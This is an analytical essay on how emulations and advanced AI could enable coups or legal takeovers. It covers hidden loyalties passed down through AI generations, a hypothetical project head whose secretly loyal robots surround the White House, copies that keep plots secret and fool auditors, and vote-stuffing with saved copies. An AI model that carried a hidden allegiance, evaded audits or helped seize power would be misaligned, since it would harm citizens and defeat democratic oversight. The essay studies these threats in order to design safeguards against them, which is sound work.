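A team that stayed ahead of every rival would still need soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power stations running, and any of them could refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society disliked how it ran the country. He also thinks an American president would struggle to get soldiers to help with an illegal seizure of power, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

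A ruler with enough copied workers would need much less of the granted authority that Patel had in mind, because the copies could do the work of anyone who refused.

Refusal works as a check partly because people differ. If a general orders a thousand soldiers to arrest the members of parliament, and each soldier has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, about a hundred will refuse. If the general instead has a thousand robots, each run by a copy of the same soldier, and the copies all decide alike, there is a 90 per cent chance that none refuses.

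Copies could also keep a plot secret more easily than a group of different people. If a hundred people know about a plot and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the plot has only a 13 per cent chance of staying secret. If the hundred are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 98 per cent. Real copies would differ a little, so the true figure would fall between the two.

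### Who the workers obey

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The first emulations would be less capable, but much of the argument is about whom the workers obey, and that part also applies to emulations.

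They think the people most likely to try are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers, all of whom already run organizations. The head of Shulman's private firm would belong to this group only once the firm had become a leading AI project.

One danger is a workforce that is openly loyal to its leader, which could arise without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a hostile power hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. Leaders like obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and it is hard to specify in advance exactly when a soldier should refuse. Davidson says in the interview that current law might allow the government to program such robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

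An emulated soldier would already have a conscience and some idea of what the law forbids, so nobody would have to program these in. That makes emulations safer than robots if a parliament or a court has a say in who is scanned, but perhaps no safer if the ruler alone chooses.

Workers might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while serving somebody else. A spymaster has to recruit human agents one at a time, but a whole copied workforce can inherit its loyalty from a few compromised minds. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI project whose systems help to build the next generation of AI, because each generation could pass the loyalty on until an army bought systems that had it. With emulations, the hidden loyalty might be the private allegiance of the person scanned.

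The remaining danger is that a few people get capabilities nobody else has. If everyone had them, groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each project. Managers would withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and then from most staff, though a chief executive could still demand access. AI would also replace many of the researchers who now need access for their work.

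These dangers reinforce one another. Forethought imagines a man called Dr Reeves, who runs a government AI project and replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him, and the army buys those later systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves's robots surround the White House. He may well think he is preventing a disaster, which makes the story more believable than one about a man who only wants to rule.

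### How many copies a coup would take

A coup doesn't require a majority of the army. Forethought notes that some have succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of automated forces could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

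On the middle estimates, the computers assumed for 2026 could run at most 10,000 emulations, far too few to replace the about 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. But 10,000 would be enough for ten or more battalions, if there were robots for them to control. So although the shortage of computing power makes it hard to believe that a team of emulations could outwork the world, it offers less protection against a coup.

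An elected leader could also gradually remove the checks on their power, as Davidson says happened in Venezuela. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap copied officials, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave supporters alone. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few firms staffed by copies would depend less on its citizens' taxes. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable.

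### When every copy has a vote

Copying could also bring power without force if the law treated each copy as a citizen. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that under the widely accepted principles of equal votes and freedom to reproduce, minds that copy themselves quickly would become an enormous majority, entitled to control taxes, benefits and property law.

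Paying benefits to copies would be an early problem. A fund that pays a million people $20,000 a year each could pay only $2,000 each once nine million copies had joined them. A copy might live on that if computing were cheap, but a human couldn't.

If the law counts a saved copy as a sleeping citizen, an owner of emulations might be able to swing an election without enough computers to run all the voters at once. The copies could take turns. The owner would wake one, give it five minutes to vote, save it and wake the next. Suppose a country has 100 million voters and the losing side is four million votes behind. Computers that can run 10,000 emulations at a time would get through four million voters in about 33 hours, provided the owner had somewhere to store all the copies. At $40,000 an hour, the estimated cost of running an emulation today, each vote would cost about $3,300 and all four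 million about $13 billion. At $10 an hour, the total would fall to about $3.3 million.

A legislature that thought about this would not let anyone win elections by making copies that vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", for example by making people share their vote with their copies. If such a rule would be fair for humans, it may also be fair for digital minds.

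*Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, contains several more proposals. The table applies some of these rules to a town of 100 voters in which one woman wants to make 900 copies of herself.

| Rule | Share of the vote held by her and her copies | What each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy votes | 90 per cent | a full vote |
| Copies share the original's vote | 1 per cent | 1/901 of a vote |
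| Copies vote after 18 years | 1 per cent at first, then 90 per cent | nothing, then a full vote |
| One copy allowed per person | 2 per cent | a full vote, but 899 copies never exist |

Sharing the vote works best at stopping a takeover, but it gives nine-tenths of the town only 1 per cent of the voting power. That seems reasonable on the first day, when the copies are nearly the same person. After twenty years they will have different jobs, friends and opinions, and they could fairly complain that other people make the laws they live under. One participant would also apply the rule to children, so parents would give up part of their vote for each child. That is consistent, but I doubt many parents would support it.

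A waiting period before copies can vote prevents people from gaining votes by copying themselves the week before an election. Children, who may well grow up to share their parents' politics, already wait 18 years to vote. But if the 18 years are measured in experience, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed completes them in under a week. If they are calendar years, the wait feels like 18,000 years to that emulation. Owners could also favour minds whose opinions hardly change, in which case the wait would achieve little.

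Limits on copying avoid both problems, but somebody has to enforce them. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or a bond that pays for the new mind's needs. A bond protects the welfare budget, but anyone rich enough can still pay to create voters. A government that discovers illegal copies must either deny them rights, which creates an underclass, or grant them rights, which rewards the person who broke the law. One contributor to *Ideas wanted* proposed that illegal copiers should forfeit their rights and property to the copy. Another answered that someone about to be copied has no reason to care more about one version than the other.

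The simplest remedy is to give emulations no vote. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about this, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They accept that a very alien digital mind might deserve different treatment, but say emulations are too much like us for this to apply to them.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating digital minds that would reliably support humans' rights and property. Humans might do very well, since even 0.01 per cent of a vastly richer economy could be a fortune. Shulman and Bostrom ask, though, whether it is wrong to engineer someone's consent. The approach also has a political problem. Whoever designs the majority's opinions, or chooses which like-minded people to scan, largely decides how the majority votes, so a safeguard meant for all humans could easily end up protecting one party.

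All of these rules need a reliable count of the minds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain that it is already hard to tell which AI caused a harm, because AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish. Keeping a register of voters would be hard for the same reason. Still, the legal route to power is easier to block than a coup, as long as people write the rules before the copies can outvote them.

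### Which checks would weaken

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) examine what happens to the checks on an American president when AI replaces officials. The first check they consider is officials' ability to refuse illegal orders. An official can decline such an order with some legal protection, and may fear prosecution under the next president for obeying it. An AI system has no such protection or fear unless the law requires its makers to build in something similar.

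The public would also be less likely to learn of government wrongdoing. It learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because soldiers and officials spoke up. Governments will design AI systems to keep secrets, and may give them the most controversial work for that reason.

Courts need time to rule. If a judge takes two days to hear an urgent request, an agency staffed by emulations running 1,000 times as fast as humans can do about five and a half years of work before the ruling. Even if the court later awards compensation, that can't undo all the harm. Courts also need officials to carry out their orders, and they need to know who did what. If nobody can tell which agency was behind an attack on a politician's computer, a judge can't order it to stop.

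Rival agencies check one another because they have different staff, habits and ambitions. An army, a police force and a tax office staffed by copies of the same loyal official would do little to check one another. Copies given conflicting instructions may still fight, as the AI copies in Anthropic's experiment did, but a president who commands all three agencies could resolve the conflict.

The need for legitimacy would be a more lasting constraint. Rulers need legitimacy partly because people may refuse orders they think are unlawful, or join a general strike against a government that depends on their work. Copies could remove both problems at home by replacing these workers. But they wouldn't make other countries recognise the new government or trade with it, and losing that trade would hurt a country that can't make its own chips.

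At first, the strongest check would be the people who own and guard physical things. Emulations run in buildings that need electricity, and a technician can switch them off. Other people control the armouries, ports and warehouses. A new group would have to win these people over one by one. Robots would weaken this check, and they may become cheap. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1.

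Copying would help people in office much more than outsiders, who have more recruiting to do. In an interview with Executive Functions, Rozenshtein predicts that even the AI of the next three to five years could massively increase a president's control over the executive branch. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly worries that there will be too few "fingers on the button" if a handful of people can operate an army of drones.

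However, officials who can block an illegal order can also block a lawful one they dislike, and voters may reasonably want the president they elected to get things done. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and some of them would like AI to play a large part in government.

### Safeguards and objections to them

Forethought recommends that AI systems used by a government should follow the law and refuse to serve a party's interests, and that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that humans should be able to shut the weapons down remotely.

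A constitutional crisis would be difficult for a machine to handle because both sides would say the law is with them. It would be dangerous for the machine to obey whichever side sounds more convincing, but also to do nothing while a small group takes over.

Anthropic already has a rule of this kind. The constitution it wrote for its AI, Claude, says that seizures of power have always needed many hands. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, observes that we usually reserve this role for people with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors, and makes clear that it is unusual for a product.

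A legal commentary in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution". A real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, while this one was written by a company for its own product, and the company can rewrite it. An emulation's conscience would be harder to rewrite, at least until engineers learned to edit minds, but an owner who disliked it could scan somebody else.

Rules are little use if a system only pretends to follow them, so Forethought also wants independent auditors with access to the model's internals and training data to look for hidden loyalties. But a project far ahead of everyone else may understand its systems better than any auditor does. If it audits itself with its own AI, that AI may share the hidden loyalty. Auditors of emulations could interview the person scanned and test fresh copies, but ruling out rare betrayals would take a great many tests.

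Buying military AI from several suppliers prevents one corrupt supplier from controlling all of it, unless the suppliers all use the same project's AI to design their products. Davidson's remark about the loyal 10 per cent suggests another weakness. If there were ten equal suppliers, each would provide a tenth of the force, which might be enough for a coup if the rest stood by. Having several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the remaining forces will actively resist. If the military AIs were emulations, the suppliers would also need to scan different people.

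Forethought's last main proposal is to share access, so that no small group has abilities that everyone else lacks. It would share skill at strategy widely, including with opposition parties, and give hacking skills first to the people who defend important systems. Military research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. The objection is that sharing a dangerous ability also helps terrorists and hostile states. This risk is serious for weapons design but much smaller for political advice.

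A government deciding whether to merge its country's AI projects into one faces the same trade-off. A single project could be more secure and wouldn't have to race against domestic competitors, but nobody outside it would have the skill to check its work. Forethought would avoid a merger unless other risks required it.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can be changed only if both sides agree. It also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy chance came up, so safeguards could work by keeping such chances rare. This seems plausible for a chief executive who has never thought about a coup, but much less plausible for a president who is already dismantling the courts.

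O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could strengthen the other branches of government. Officials' AI systems might report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders, and agencies might need Congress's approval before using each system. These are proposed as research questions, and nobody knows yet how well such measures would work. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse the power to restrain AI projects by slowing down every company except a favourite.

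### How much exclusive access already exists

AI companies already use AI to do some of their researchers' work. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They also calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of millions of them, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

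Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. They fear that people with secret access to much better AI could use it to influence important decision-makers. Existing reporting laws might not reveal such access, because they either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure.

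Anthropic and OpenAI are also debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The reason is safety, and it may be a good one, but the result would be close to the exclusive access that Forethought warned about a year and a half earlier. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

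This is still far from giving a leader a large force of loyal minds. Mills's sources say the strongest models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, so a leader with sole access to them may not be able to make them obey. Rivals also have strong models of their own. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates were willing to talk to a reporter about them. That willingness is a check on power, and it would be much weaker if copies of a few discreet employees did most of the work.
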